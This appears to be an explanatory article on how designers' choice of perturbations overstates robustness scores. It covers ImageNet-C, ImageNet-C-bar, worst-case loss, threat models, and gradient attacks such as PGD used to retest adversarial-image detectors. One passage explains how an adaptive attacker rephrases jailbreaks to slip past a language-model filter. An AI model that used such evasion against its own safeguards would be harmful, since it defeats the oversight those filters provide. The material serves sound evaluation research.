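# Who chooses the perturbations in robustness tests, and why designers' own choices overstate robustness

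## What a robustness test measures and how the choice of perturbations changes the result

A robustness test measures how well a system keeps working when its inputs or surroundings change. The tester measures the system's performance under ordinary conditions, makes a change, called a perturbation, and measures it again. The drop in performance is the perturbation's effect. Engineers run such tests on image classifiers, robots and language models because a system that works well in the laboratory may later encounter fog, a slippery floor or a badly spelt question.

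The changes that a robustness test allows form its perturbation set, and a robustness score is meaningful only relative to that set. The designer, meaning the research team or company that built the system, often chooses the set. The designer usually knows the system best, and also has the most reason to hope that it passes.

### Perturbation sets in three fields

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced an image recognition test called ImageNet-C. The test applies 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow and motion blur, to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Each corruption is applied at five strengths, and the classifier still has to name the object in the picture.

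In reinforcement learning, a program uses trial and error to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that earn reward. Robustness tests in this field perturb a whole environment. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than sixty simulated tasks, most of them for robots, in which a tester can change gravity, wind or friction, add noise to the sensor readings, or alter an action after the policy has chosen it.

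Testers can perturb a language model's input by rewording it. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patients' descriptions of their symptoms in a more colourful, emotional tone, then asked five models whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, agreed with the majority of physicians 91.7% of the time on the original messages. Its agreement fell by 10.1 percentage points on the colourful versions.

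Such a comparison is fair only if the right answer stays the same after the change, and an emotional message might reasonably suggest a sicker patient. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation did not move. GPT-4o lost 3.6 points there, averaged over four kinds of rewriting, while the physicians' own accuracy rose by 0.8 points. (The 10.1 points concern the colourful tone alone, so the two GPT-4o figures are not directly comparable.)

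It is also hard to change only one thing at a time. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had 1,000 medical exam cases retold in patients' voices, and 12 open models made 26% more errors on these than on retellings in a clinician's voice. But the patients' versions were more than twice as long and often contained extra details, such as a home remedy. The researchers found that neither length nor added content explained the gap, but they still did not attribute it to voice alone.

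### Average-case and worst-case robustness

A test with many perturbations produces many results, and the tester needs a rule for combining them. Average-case robustness is the mean performance over the perturbation set. Hendrycks and Dietterich define it as the classifier's average accuracy when each corruption is weighted by approximately how often it occurs in the real world.

Worst-case robustness is the performance that remains when every input receives the most damaging change that the set allows. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, write N(x) for all the permitted versions of an input x, including x itself. With f for the model, y for the correct answer and ℓ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, the worst-case loss is:

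L(N) = E [ max ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ in N(x) ]

For each input, the formula takes the largest loss over all permitted versions x′. It then takes the expected value, E, of that largest loss over all the inputs the system might receive. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, the result is the share of inputs for which at least one permitted change causes an error.

Average and worst-case accuracy can be very far apart. For example, a classifier might be tested on ten photographs under ten perturbations, where each perturbation makes it fail on only one photograph, a different one each time. Accuracy is 90% under every perturbation, so the average is 90%. Worst-case accuracy is zero, because for each photograph there is a perturbation that makes the classifier fail.

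Reinforcement learning has its own version of the formula. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a set of notes on the theory, defines an "uncertainty set" of plausible rules for how the environment responds to an action. A policy's worst-case score is its lowest expected total reward across that set. This score depends on the single worst environment, whereas Dai and colleagues pick the worst change separately for each input.

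The right measure depends on where the perturbations come from. An average over realistic weather reflects what users will encounter, because weather varies independently of a classifier's weaknesses. Attackers look for those weaknesses, so an average that includes many ineffective attacks would be a poor measure of the danger.

### Why a narrow set can only lower worst-case loss

Suppose that a set T allows every change that a set S allows, and perhaps more. Take any input and find the change in S that does the most damage. That change is in T too, so the largest loss over T is at least as great. This holds for every input, so it also holds for the expected value:

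L(S) ≤ L(T)

When a designer leaves perturbations out of a worst-case test, the system's measured robustness either rises or stays the same.

Many tests on images let an attacker alter each pixel by up to some limit. A larger limit permits every change that a smaller one does, so raising it can never improve a classifier's worst-case accuracy. But it can change how classifiers rank, including which comes first, because some lose accuracy faster than others. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that moving away from the customary limit changed the rank of nearly every defence they examined. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, 17 defences moved by at least five places under one measure of perturbation size.

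Dai and colleagues used the same reasoning to define an unforeseen adversary. The designer trains a system against S, and the real attacker uses T. If T lies inside S, the adversary is foreseen, and a low loss on S guarantees a loss at least as low on T. If S lies strictly inside T, the adversary is unforeseen. The loss on T is then at least as high as the loss on S, but it is unclear how much higher.

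They split the error that the designer risks into two parts. Write M(S) for the loss measured on a finite sample of inputs. Then:

L(T) − M(S) = [L(T) − L(S)] + [L(S) − M(S)]

The second bracket is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks with more test inputs. The first bracket comes from the choice of set, so more data from S will not reduce it. Dai and colleagues proved that the first bracket cannot exceed a constant times the "variation" over T. Variation is the expected largest distance between the features a network computes, before it reaches an answer, from two permitted versions of the same input. The constant reflects how sharply the network's last stage and the loss respond to changes in those features. A designer who does not know T cannot compute this limit, so Dai and colleagues assume a link between variation over S and variation over T. They then train networks to keep variation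 over S small, which improved robustness to unforeseen attacks in their experiments.

This argument applies only to nested sets of perturbations. A set of fogs and a set of blurs do not contain one another, so the argument does not establish which will give the higher loss.

### Averages can err in either direction

No similar rule exists for averages. Adding a mild perturbation to the set raises the mean score and adding a severe one lowers it, so a designer's set may well be harsher than real use. *Automatic Differential Diagnosis using Transformer-Based Multi-Label Sequence Classification* (2024), which describes a diagnosis program, put typing errors into half the sentences about symptoms and medical history and noted that real text rarely contains so many. For *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues invented six highly artificial distortions for photographs and raised the strongest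 level until either people or a reference model did no better than guess. A model can average poorly on such a test and still do well on ordinary pictures.

Even with a fixed list of perturbations, the result depends on how they are weighted. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven robot-control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, under 22 perturbations. Each perturbation counted equally, and because ten concerned vision and only two the physical environment, vision had the most influence on the total. On average, the models kept 57.8% of their unperturbed success rate. Weighting the five groups of perturbations equally would have given 60.1%, and testing only environmental changes would have given 73.8%. None of these weightings reflects how often working robots meet each disturbance. *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative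 systems that use COBOL code inputs* (2025), a study of AI tools for an old business programming language, points out that a damaging perturbation may not matter if it rarely occurs in practice.

### Four causes of overstatement

When a designer's score is too high, it is usually because of one or more of four errors: narrow coverage, weak search, train-test overlap, and selection on the test.

Narrow coverage means the perturbation set leaves out changes that would cause failure. Suppose a model scores 95% on seven of ten perturbation types and 40% on the other three. A test using five of the seven easy types gives 95%, while the average over all ten is 78.5% and the score on the worst type is 40%. (Strict worst-case accuracy, which counts an input as correct only if the model handles it under every type, could be lower still, since different inputs may fail under different types.) A random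 draw of five types would contain only easy ones one time in twelve, but designers do not choose at random, and the types they think of first may be the ones they built the system to handle.

In Chen and colleagues' robot tests, the model OpenVLA-OFT kept about 65% of its normal success when the instruction was reworded, ambiguous or misspelt, but only 0.4% when the instruction contained distracting content. Its average on the language tests is about 65% without the distractors and about 49% with them. Most of the other models did far better with the same distractors, so a set of perturbations that is wide enough for one model can miss the main weakness of another. The strength of a perturbation can matter as much as its type, since OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its normal success under mild motion blur and 2.2% under strong blur.

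Gu and colleagues find this problem throughout research on robust reinforcement learning, where designers often test their policies in environments that can be "narrow or over-fitted to the proposed algorithms". Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, later tested 17 robust learning methods under 273 perturbation settings. The kind of change a method was designed to withstand did not reliably predict where it did well. Two medical classifiers in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) show how widely reasonable choices of perturbations can differ. The developers of a kidney cancer classifier tested it with deliberate attacks on the images, while the developers of a tuberculosis classifier moved it from Chinese to American X-rays. Both teams measured robustness by comparing the same accuracy statistic before and after the change.

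Weak search is a different failure, in which the damaging change is in the set but the test does not find it. If an attack works with probability p on each independent try, the chance that it works at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack that works once in 100 tries on average will succeed at least once 9.6% of the time in 10 tries, 63% of the time in 100, and almost always in 1,000. A designer therefore learns little from seeing no failures in ten tries.

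Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that tests of language models typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use answer billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in a test can therefore be routine in public use. As a partial remedy, they measured how likely each test query was to produce the bad behaviour, even if it had not yet done so, and used this to extrapolate from 900 queries to 90,000. Of their forecasts about misuse, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

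Random trials are a poor way to find a worst case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of producing even one failure. A directed search, which uses each result to choose the next attempt, can do much better, but it doesn't guarantee finding the worst case. The largest loss that an attack finds is never greater than the largest loss that exists, so any error from an incomplete search overstates the system's robustness. Scionis and colleagues point out that high accuracy under attack in published tests of image defences may reflect a strong defence "or simply a weak attack", and the standard set of four attacks doesn't show which.

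Train-test overlap arises when the system has trained on changes that resemble those in the test. A classifier trained on thousands of foggy photographs may recognise objects in fog but fail in smoke. Its score on fog is accurate for fog, but it is not evidence of how the classifier will handle changes that were absent from its training. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier experiments in which training on one type of blur was not enough to handle other blurs. They asked researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, and to say so if they did.

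That request depends on researchers knowing what is in their training data. Li and colleagues searched LAION, a huge collection of web images used to train many vision models, and easily found noisy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C. On a statistical measure of the distance between image collections, ImageNet-C was about 40 from LAION, while the artificial distortions Li and colleagues created were about 70 from it. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore come from a general ability to cope with strange pictures or from earlier exposure to similar ones. The comparison makes exposure likely but does not measure how much it adds to any model's score.

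A team selects on the test when it picks versions or settings by their scores on the same test it later reports. Suppose that 20 versions of a system are equally good, and that chance shifts each version's score with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of the 20 scores will be on average about 5.6 points (1.87 standard deviations) above the true score. The average excess is about 1.7 points with two versions and about 7.5 with a hundred, so much of it comes from the first few versions.

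Real versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates that part by multiplying the lead by the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. If that share is one half, half of the lead is luck. Testing the chosen version again on fresh cases removes the bias, because luck on the first test does not carry over.

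Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, showed the effect by submitting two identical copies of one model to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote between anonymous answers. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. The margins of error overlapped, as they should for identical models, yet a company that published only the better result would have gained four places. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' preferences and does not test robustness, but picking the best score has the same statistical effect in both cases.

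### What the attacker knows

Security tests also require choosing a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do, and which determines the perturbation set. Carlini and colleagues distinguish attackers with white-box access, who know the model completely, including its parameters (the numbers it learned in training), from attackers with black-box access, who do not. Black-box attackers differ in how many queries they can make, whether they see the model's probabilities or only its final answer, and whether they have the training data. Someone who downloads a model with public parameters has white-box access, while a customer of an online service normally has black-box access.

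White-box and black-box attackers may be allowed to alter each pixel by the same amount, but the white-box attacker can use its extra knowledge to calculate which alterations will do the most harm. White-box access therefore makes the search stronger without necessarily enlarging the perturbation set. A white-box attacker can also do everything a black-box attacker can, so a system that truly withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box attacks, though withstanding black-box attacks doesn't guarantee that it will withstand white-box ones.

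Cryptographers have long held that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public, a principle the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in the 19th century. Applied to machine learning, it means that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows its design. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep a small secret, as long as the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers that the defence draws afresh for each query qualify. A fixed set of random numbers added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover them by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

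The principle also applies to how testers attack a defence. A static attack is fixed before the attacker sees the defence and reused unchanged, while an adaptive attack is built or tuned against that particular defence. Suppose a filter protects a language model from jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to give help it should refuse. If the filter looks for phrases from last year's jailbreaks, a static collection of those jailbreaks will fail, but an attacker who knows how the filter works will phrase the request differently. Only the adaptive attack tests how much protection the filter adds, which is why Carlini and colleagues put adaptive attacks at the centre of their guidelines for image defences, and why other researchers later used them to retest twelve defences for language models.

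An adaptive attack has to stay within the designer's stated threat model. If it succeeds there, the robustness claim was false and the designer's own search for attacks was too weak. The claim may still be true if an attack succeeds only by going outside those limits, but the test then covered too narrow a range of perturbations for anyone facing attackers who ignore them.

### Why honest designers overstate robustness

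A designer can make all four errors in good faith. The designer lists the failures that come to mind, builds the system to survive them, and then draws the test from the same list. If nobody on the team imagined a failure, the system isn't built to survive it and the test doesn't include it.

Weak search has more to do with the designer's state of mind. Carlini and colleagues observe that after much effort on a defence, it is easy to assume it works, especially when the standard attacks fail. They ask designers to then change their outlook completely and try as hard as they can to break what they have built. This is difficult because writing a good attack takes time and a somewhat different skill, and the designer has just spent months becoming convinced that the defence works.

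Training data can overlap with a test's perturbations without the designer's knowledge, since nobody has checked hundreds of millions of web images for blur. Selecting among models is also a normal part of development. Singh and colleagues, in their study of the leaderboard, describe how developers commonly finish with several candidate models, each better at different tasks, and must choose one. A robustness score is a sensible basis for that choice, but it is a mistake to publish the same score afterwards as if it were a fresh measurement.

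Designers also repair a system when it does badly on the test, and usually stop once it does well. By publication they have fixed the failures that the test could detect, so most of the remaining failures are of kinds it could not detect.

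## Image corruptions: ImageNet-C and a second set chosen to differ from it

A shared test prevents research teams from choosing perturbations that suit their own systems. Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C partly for this reason, hoping to prevent cherry-picked results and changing criteria. But designers knew what the test contained and still decided what to train their classifiers on.

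The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and "digital" effects such as pixelation and heavy JPEG compression. All are synthetic, meaning that a program adds even the fog and snow to clear photographs. To score a classifier on one corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates at the five strengths and divide by the total for AlexNet, an image network from 2012. The average of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 76.7 after ordinary training.

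Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on these corruptions but allowed training on other distortions. They also supplied four extra corruptions, such as speckle noise and mud-like spatter, so that designers could tune their methods without using the test.

### Why removing the test corruptions from training is not enough

Data augmentation means adding altered copies of pictures to the training data. A designer might shift, rotate or recolour a photograph of a bicycle so that the classifier learns to recognise bicycles despite these changes. Several augmentation methods greatly improved scores on ImageNet-C. Their designers usually removed any transformation from their methods that also appeared in ImageNet-C, to keep the test fair.

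In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) used a small experiment to show why this precaution can fail. They trained several classifiers on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, overlaying randomly altered copies of each picture and using one basic type of transformation for each classifier. They then tested them on motion blur, which they had not used in training. Compared with a classifier trained on clean pictures, those trained with geometric changes did much better, and those trained with colour changes did no better.

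Several copies of a photograph laid on top of one another, each shifted slightly sideways, look much like a photograph taken with a moving camera. The classifiers had therefore effectively been trained on motion blur, although no training transformation had that name. This train-test overlap arose without anyone breaking the rules.

### Measuring how close training comes to the test

To find out how general the effect was, Mintun and colleagues needed a number for the similarity between an augmentation and a corruption. Comparing pixels would not work, because two blurs can differ at almost every pixel and still look alike. Instead they took a network trained in the ordinary way and used its last hidden layer, the list of numbers it computes just before naming the object. Write g(x) for this list when the network sees picture x, and t(x) for the picture after a transformation t. The transformation's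 features are the average change that it causes:

f(t) = average of [g(t(x)) − g(x)] over a fixed sample of pictures x

Two transformations count as similar if the distance between their features is small.

An augmentation scheme produces many different transformations at random, so Mintun and colleagues needed a way to compare a whole scheme with a corruption. They tried comparing the averages of the two. They trained classifiers on a mix of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over a picture, and tested them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of impulse noise in training, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error rate stayed low until the share was almost zero. The classifier could learn from a few noisy pictures, so the closest training example was a better guide to the error rate than the average one.

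They therefore defined the minimal sample distance:

d = min ‖f(a) − E[f(c)]‖ over all a in A

A is a random sample of transformations from the augmentation scheme, 100,000 in the experiments. E[f(c)] is the average of the features over random instances c of the corruption, and the double bars denote distance. The result is small if even one sampled augmentation is close to the corruption.

Mintun and colleagues then checked whether this distance predicts errors. They formed 2⁹ = 512 schemes from all possible combinations of nine simple transformations, five geometric and four affecting colour. They trained a classifier with each scheme and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, the version of ImageNet-C for small photographs. For each corruption, they calculated the rank correlation between distance and error, which is 1 if the schemes fall in the same order on both and near 0 if the two are unrelated.

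The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, and reached 0.86 for motion blur and 0.90 for impulse noise. It was much weaker for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). Mintun and colleagues suggest that their features represent brightness poorly because it varies too much between pictures. The result depends somewhat on which network supplies the features. With a different network, 10 of the 15 correlations were above 0.6.

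A further experiment tested the effect of similarity more directly, using AugMix, a popular augmentation method that blends several simple transformations of a picture. A normal training run draws about five million different blends. Mintun and colleagues sorted 100,000 of these by their distance from the test corruptions. Training on only the closest 100 or so improved results over ordinary AugMix by at most about one percentage point, while training on the most distant ones made results about five points worse.

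### Building ImageNet-C-bar

If gains on ImageNet-C come partly from similarity, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built a second set, ImageNet-C-bar, written with a bar over the C. They began by adapting 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, keeping them mild enough for people to recognise the objects.

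They wanted the ten corruptions least like those in ImageNet-C. But stronger distortions usually move a picture further in feature space, so choosing by distance alone would probably have selected the most destructive ones. They considered only sets of ten on which an ordinarily trained network's average error was within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C. They sampled 100,000 such sets, measured how far each corruption was from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-C, and ranked the corruptions by how much each added, on average, to a set's distance. After repeating the procedure five times, they kept the top ten. These include a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, concentric waves, sparkles, and distortions like those of rippling water.

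Mintun and colleagues chose the corruptions with a procedure that used only a network with default training. They fixed this procedure before looking at the results of any augmentation method, so a particular method's failure on a corruption could not have influenced their choice.

### How much of each gain remained

Mintun and colleagues tested AugMix and several other methods. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of a picture, and ANT adds noise from a program trained to make the classifier fail. AutoAugment applies combinations of changes that an automated search found to improve ordinary accuracy. Stylized-ImageNet repaints photographs in the style of artworks, and DeepAugment passes them through an image-processing network whose internal workings have been scrambled.

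The table gives error rates in per cent, averaged over all corruptions and strengths. Gains are differences from the baseline, in percentage points.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
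| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every gain shrank, but by very different amounts. Patch Gaussian kept an eighth of its gain, while AugMix kept about 60% and the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix kept 55%. (The gains for ANT and the two DeepAugment rows are less exact, because those models came from other teams and had different training settings.)

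The rankings changed too. Patch Gaussian and AugMix were practically tied on ImageNet-C but 4.2 points apart on ImageNet-C-bar, where Patch Gaussian fell from fifth of the seven methods to last. AutoAugment rose from last to fifth, although its lead over Stylized-ImageNet was too small to mean much. DeepAugment with AugMix stayed first and DeepAugment alone stayed second, so the original claim that these methods improve robustness still held, but the improvements were smaller.

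The broader methods generally kept more of their gains, which fits the idea behind the minimal sample distance. A method that produces many kinds of images is more likely to come close to a corruption its designer never considered. Patch Gaussian produces only noise, and three of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are types of noise.

Averages over the second set also hide large differences. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced errors by 31 points on one kind of wave-like noise but by only about two on "inverse sparkles". Without two of the ten corruptions, checkerboard and blue noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have beaten the baseline by only 0.1 and 0.2 points. Blue noise is similar in concept to the impulse noise in ImageNet-C, although the distance measure placed them far apart, so some of the remaining gain on the second set may also come from overlap with ImageNet-C.

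### Whether the second set was simply harder

ImageNet-C-bar also reflects its designers' choices, and it could be harder than ImageNet-C in some way that matching the baseline did not remove. Mintun and colleagues checked this with five models whose robustness comes mainly from something other than augmentation, such as a different architecture or much more training data. If the new corruptions were harder for robust models in general, these five should have done worse as well.

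Three of the five models did better on ImageNet-C-bar, by 2.3 to 3.4 points, and the other two did worse, by 0.1 and 1.1. All seven augmentation methods did worse, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. A difference in overall difficulty between the two sets therefore cannot explain the large losses. Small losses are harder to interpret, because the five models' scores moved by up to 3.4 points for reasons unrelated to augmentation. AutoAugment's loss of 0.7 points is well within that range, while Patch Gaussian's loss of 7.3 is far outside it.

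Overlap may not explain every loss. Stylized-ImageNet does not look like any of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, yet its error rose by 3.4 points on the second set. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it mainly helps with fine-grained distortions, which are less common in that set. If so, ImageNet-C covered too narrow a range of corruptions to show the method's limits.

The second set is also biased, because its selection favoured corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. A method might well gain more on a new corruption chosen without regard to ImageNet-C than it does on ImageNet-C-bar. Mintun and colleagues therefore propose dividing corruptions as researchers divide data, with one group for training, a second for tuning and a dissimilar third for the final test. They note that the four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C are too similar to the main 15 to be used for tuning.

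### The dispute over real photographs

Both sets consist of artificial changes, but a buyer of a classifier will want to know how it handles real photographs. In 2020, two groups published opposite conclusions about whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to real photographs.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 classifiers. They pointed out that a classifier with better ordinary accuracy will usually do better on altered or unfamiliar pictures too, so a higher score there need not mean greater robustness. To separate the two, they defined effective robustness:

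ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of classifier f on the standard test, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the unfamiliar pictures. The function β gives the typical accuracy on the unfamiliar pictures for ordinary classifiers with the same standard accuracy as f. A classifier has positive effective robustness if its acc₂ is higher than this typical accuracy.

Taori and colleagues' test sets included ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers had collected by following the original ImageNet procedure. Among classifiers with special robustness training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness to synthetic corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. Taori and colleagues concluded that synthetic tests were "at most weakly predictive" of robustness to natural changes. They added that this finding was based on averages over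 many corruptions, and that some individual corruptions predicted natural robustness better than others.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disagreed. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. The best, DeepAugment with AugMix, reduced a ResNet-50's error from 65% to 45% on the four synthetic blurs in ImageNet-C, and from 58.7% to 51.7% on the real photographs. Ordinary accuracy barely changed, so it cannot account for the improvement. Hendrycks had also co-created ImageNet-C, and the same paper introduced DeepAugment, so the group was assessing its own benchmark and method.

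Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-C is a systematic proxy for real-world robustness, but these results support a narrower conclusion. Synthetic blur ranked the methods in roughly the right order but overstated the best method's gain almost threefold, as 20 points instead of seven. Blur also accounts for only four of the 15 corruptions. Augmentation did almost nothing for classifiers trained on photographs of North American shop fronts and tested on French ones. The error of an ordinary ResNet-50 rose from 27.2% to 56.7%, and the best augmentation method reduced it only to 55.4%.

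Mintun and colleagues suggested that synthetic tests predict performance on real pictures if the two look alike, which would allow both groups' measurements to be correct. Real blur resembles synthetic blur, but ImageNetV2 consists of new photographs that nobody has deliberately degraded. Mintun and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Later work makes it plausible that the choice of corruptions matters. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 synthetic corruptions into six categories, built thousands of test sets from them, and used 21 classifiers to compare these sets with five collections of natural images. The average correlation with the natural collections was 0.67 for sets of six corruptions from only two categories, 0.70 for ImageNet-C, and 0.75 for sets of 18 corruptions spread evenly over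 all six categories.

For ImageNetV2 alone, however, Laugros and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 with ImageNet-C, while Taori and colleagues found 0.24. The two groups used different classifiers, and Laugros and colleagues measured robustness as the drop in accuracy, without adjusting for the drop that a classifier's ordinary accuracy predicts. Much of the apparent disagreement about synthetic tests may therefore come from how researchers define robustness.

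Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They compared the models' scores on the ImageNet-C corruptions with their scores on real scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. The overall correlation was 0.76, but it varied greatly by condition. Synthetic snow predicted performance in real snow well (0.87), while synthetic fog predicted performance in real fog poorly (0.35), and brightness changes predicted performance at night poorly (0.27). Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did (0.68). So a corruption may not reproduce the real condition it is named after. These correlations are also between raw scores, so they partly reflect that better models do better everywhere.

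### Recent methods and models

Some designers now report results on both sets. One example is *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), which also leaves the test's noise types out of its training noise.

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that finds the parts of a network that change least when a picture is corrupted, then creates variations of them. It lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C and by 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar. When added to AugMix, it lowered mCE by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but raised it by 0.6 on ImageNet-C-bar. ImageNet-C results alone would usually overstate the method's benefit, although an older network, VGG19, gained more on ImageNet-C-bar (3.5 points) than on ImageNet-C (1.9).

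Some web pictures are already blurred or noisy, so the training data of models that learn from them can overlap with the test corruptions whatever augmentations the designer chooses. ImageNet-C has also become fairly easy for many of these models. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests methods for steering image models, kept only Gaussian and shot noise from ImageNet-C because none of the other corruptions lowered accuracy consistently across the networks it examined.

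Li and colleagues compared how 40 models ranked on ImageNet-C and on LAION-C, their own set of artificial distortions. All 40 had at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C. The Kendall correlation between the rankings was 0.66, so if there are no ties, roughly one pair of models in six is in the opposite order on the two sets.

Overlap does not fully explain the newer models' performance. The best model in the LAION-C study had probably never seen such distortions, yet it recognised 67.5% of the distorted pictures, compared with 55.2% for the best of 19 human participants. GPT-4o scored 54.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2% and an ordinary ResNet-50 19.9%. Li and colleagues suspect that the best models partly rely on background clues, so their success may not carry over to pictures that lack such clues.

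Li and colleagues chose their distortions partly because models did poorly on them in early trials, whereas Mintun and colleagues had matched the difficulty of their two sets. Low scores on LAION-C are therefore partly a result of its design. To check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to identify the objects, Li and colleagues trained one large model on the same six distortions. Its average accuracy on LAION-C rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted pictures fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%. The model had learned to handle the distortions without becoming better at ordinary recognition, and Li and colleagues ask other researchers not to train on LAION-C except to analyse it.

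## Defences against adversarial images and the attacks written to break them

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, to make a particular classifier get it wrong. Between 2017 and 2020, three teams of researchers retested 32 published methods of resisting or detecting such images, and nearly all did much worse than their designers had reported.

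### Pixel limits and gradient attacks

A tester needs a rule for which altered pictures still count as the same picture. No formula captures what looks the same to a person, so researchers usually limit the size of the change instead. A digital picture is a list of colour values. If d is the list of differences between the altered picture and the original, the size of the change is its Lp norm:

‖d‖ₚ = (Σ |dᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

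With p = 2, the Lp norm is ordinary straight-line distance, which lets an attacker change a few values a lot or many values a little. As p grows, the largest difference counts for more, and in the limit, L∞, the norm is the largest change to any value. The perturbation set is the Lp ball of all pictures within a chosen distance ε of the original. Many of the tests below use an L∞ ball with ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, which lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

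Carlini and colleagues concede in their guidelines that such limits match real threats poorly, since few real attackers care how far each pixel moves. They defend the convention because it lets designers make a precise claim that others can test. They also argue that a system that fails against these small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks.

Even a small ball is far too large to search by trial and error. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). If each can take 17 values, from 8 below the original to 8 above it, the ball contains about 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures.

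Gradient attacks use calculus to decide where to look. The gradient of the loss gives, for every colour value at once, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. Networks learn from much the same calculation, but training changes the parameters to lower the loss, while an attack changes the picture to raise it. The most common attack, projected gradient descent or PGD, starts from a random picture in the ball and repeats this step:

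xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

Here ∇L(xᵢ, y) is the gradient at the current picture xᵢ, whose correct label is y. The sign function keeps only the direction for each colour value, so every value moves up or down by the step size α. Proj then brings any value beyond the limit back within it. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step.

If PGD takes too few steps, or steps of the wrong size, it can end on an image much less damaging than the worst one in the ball, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

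### Ten detectors, retested in 2017

Early attempts to make classifiers label adversarial images correctly mostly failed, so some designers tried to detect the images and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. They considered attackers who did not know a detector existed, attackers who knew everything about it, and attackers who knew its type but not its parameters.

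Six of the ten detectors proved much weaker than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them. One of the six, a second network that read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of images made with simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner then used a stronger attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. The best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of these images and also rejected 28% of ordinary pictures.

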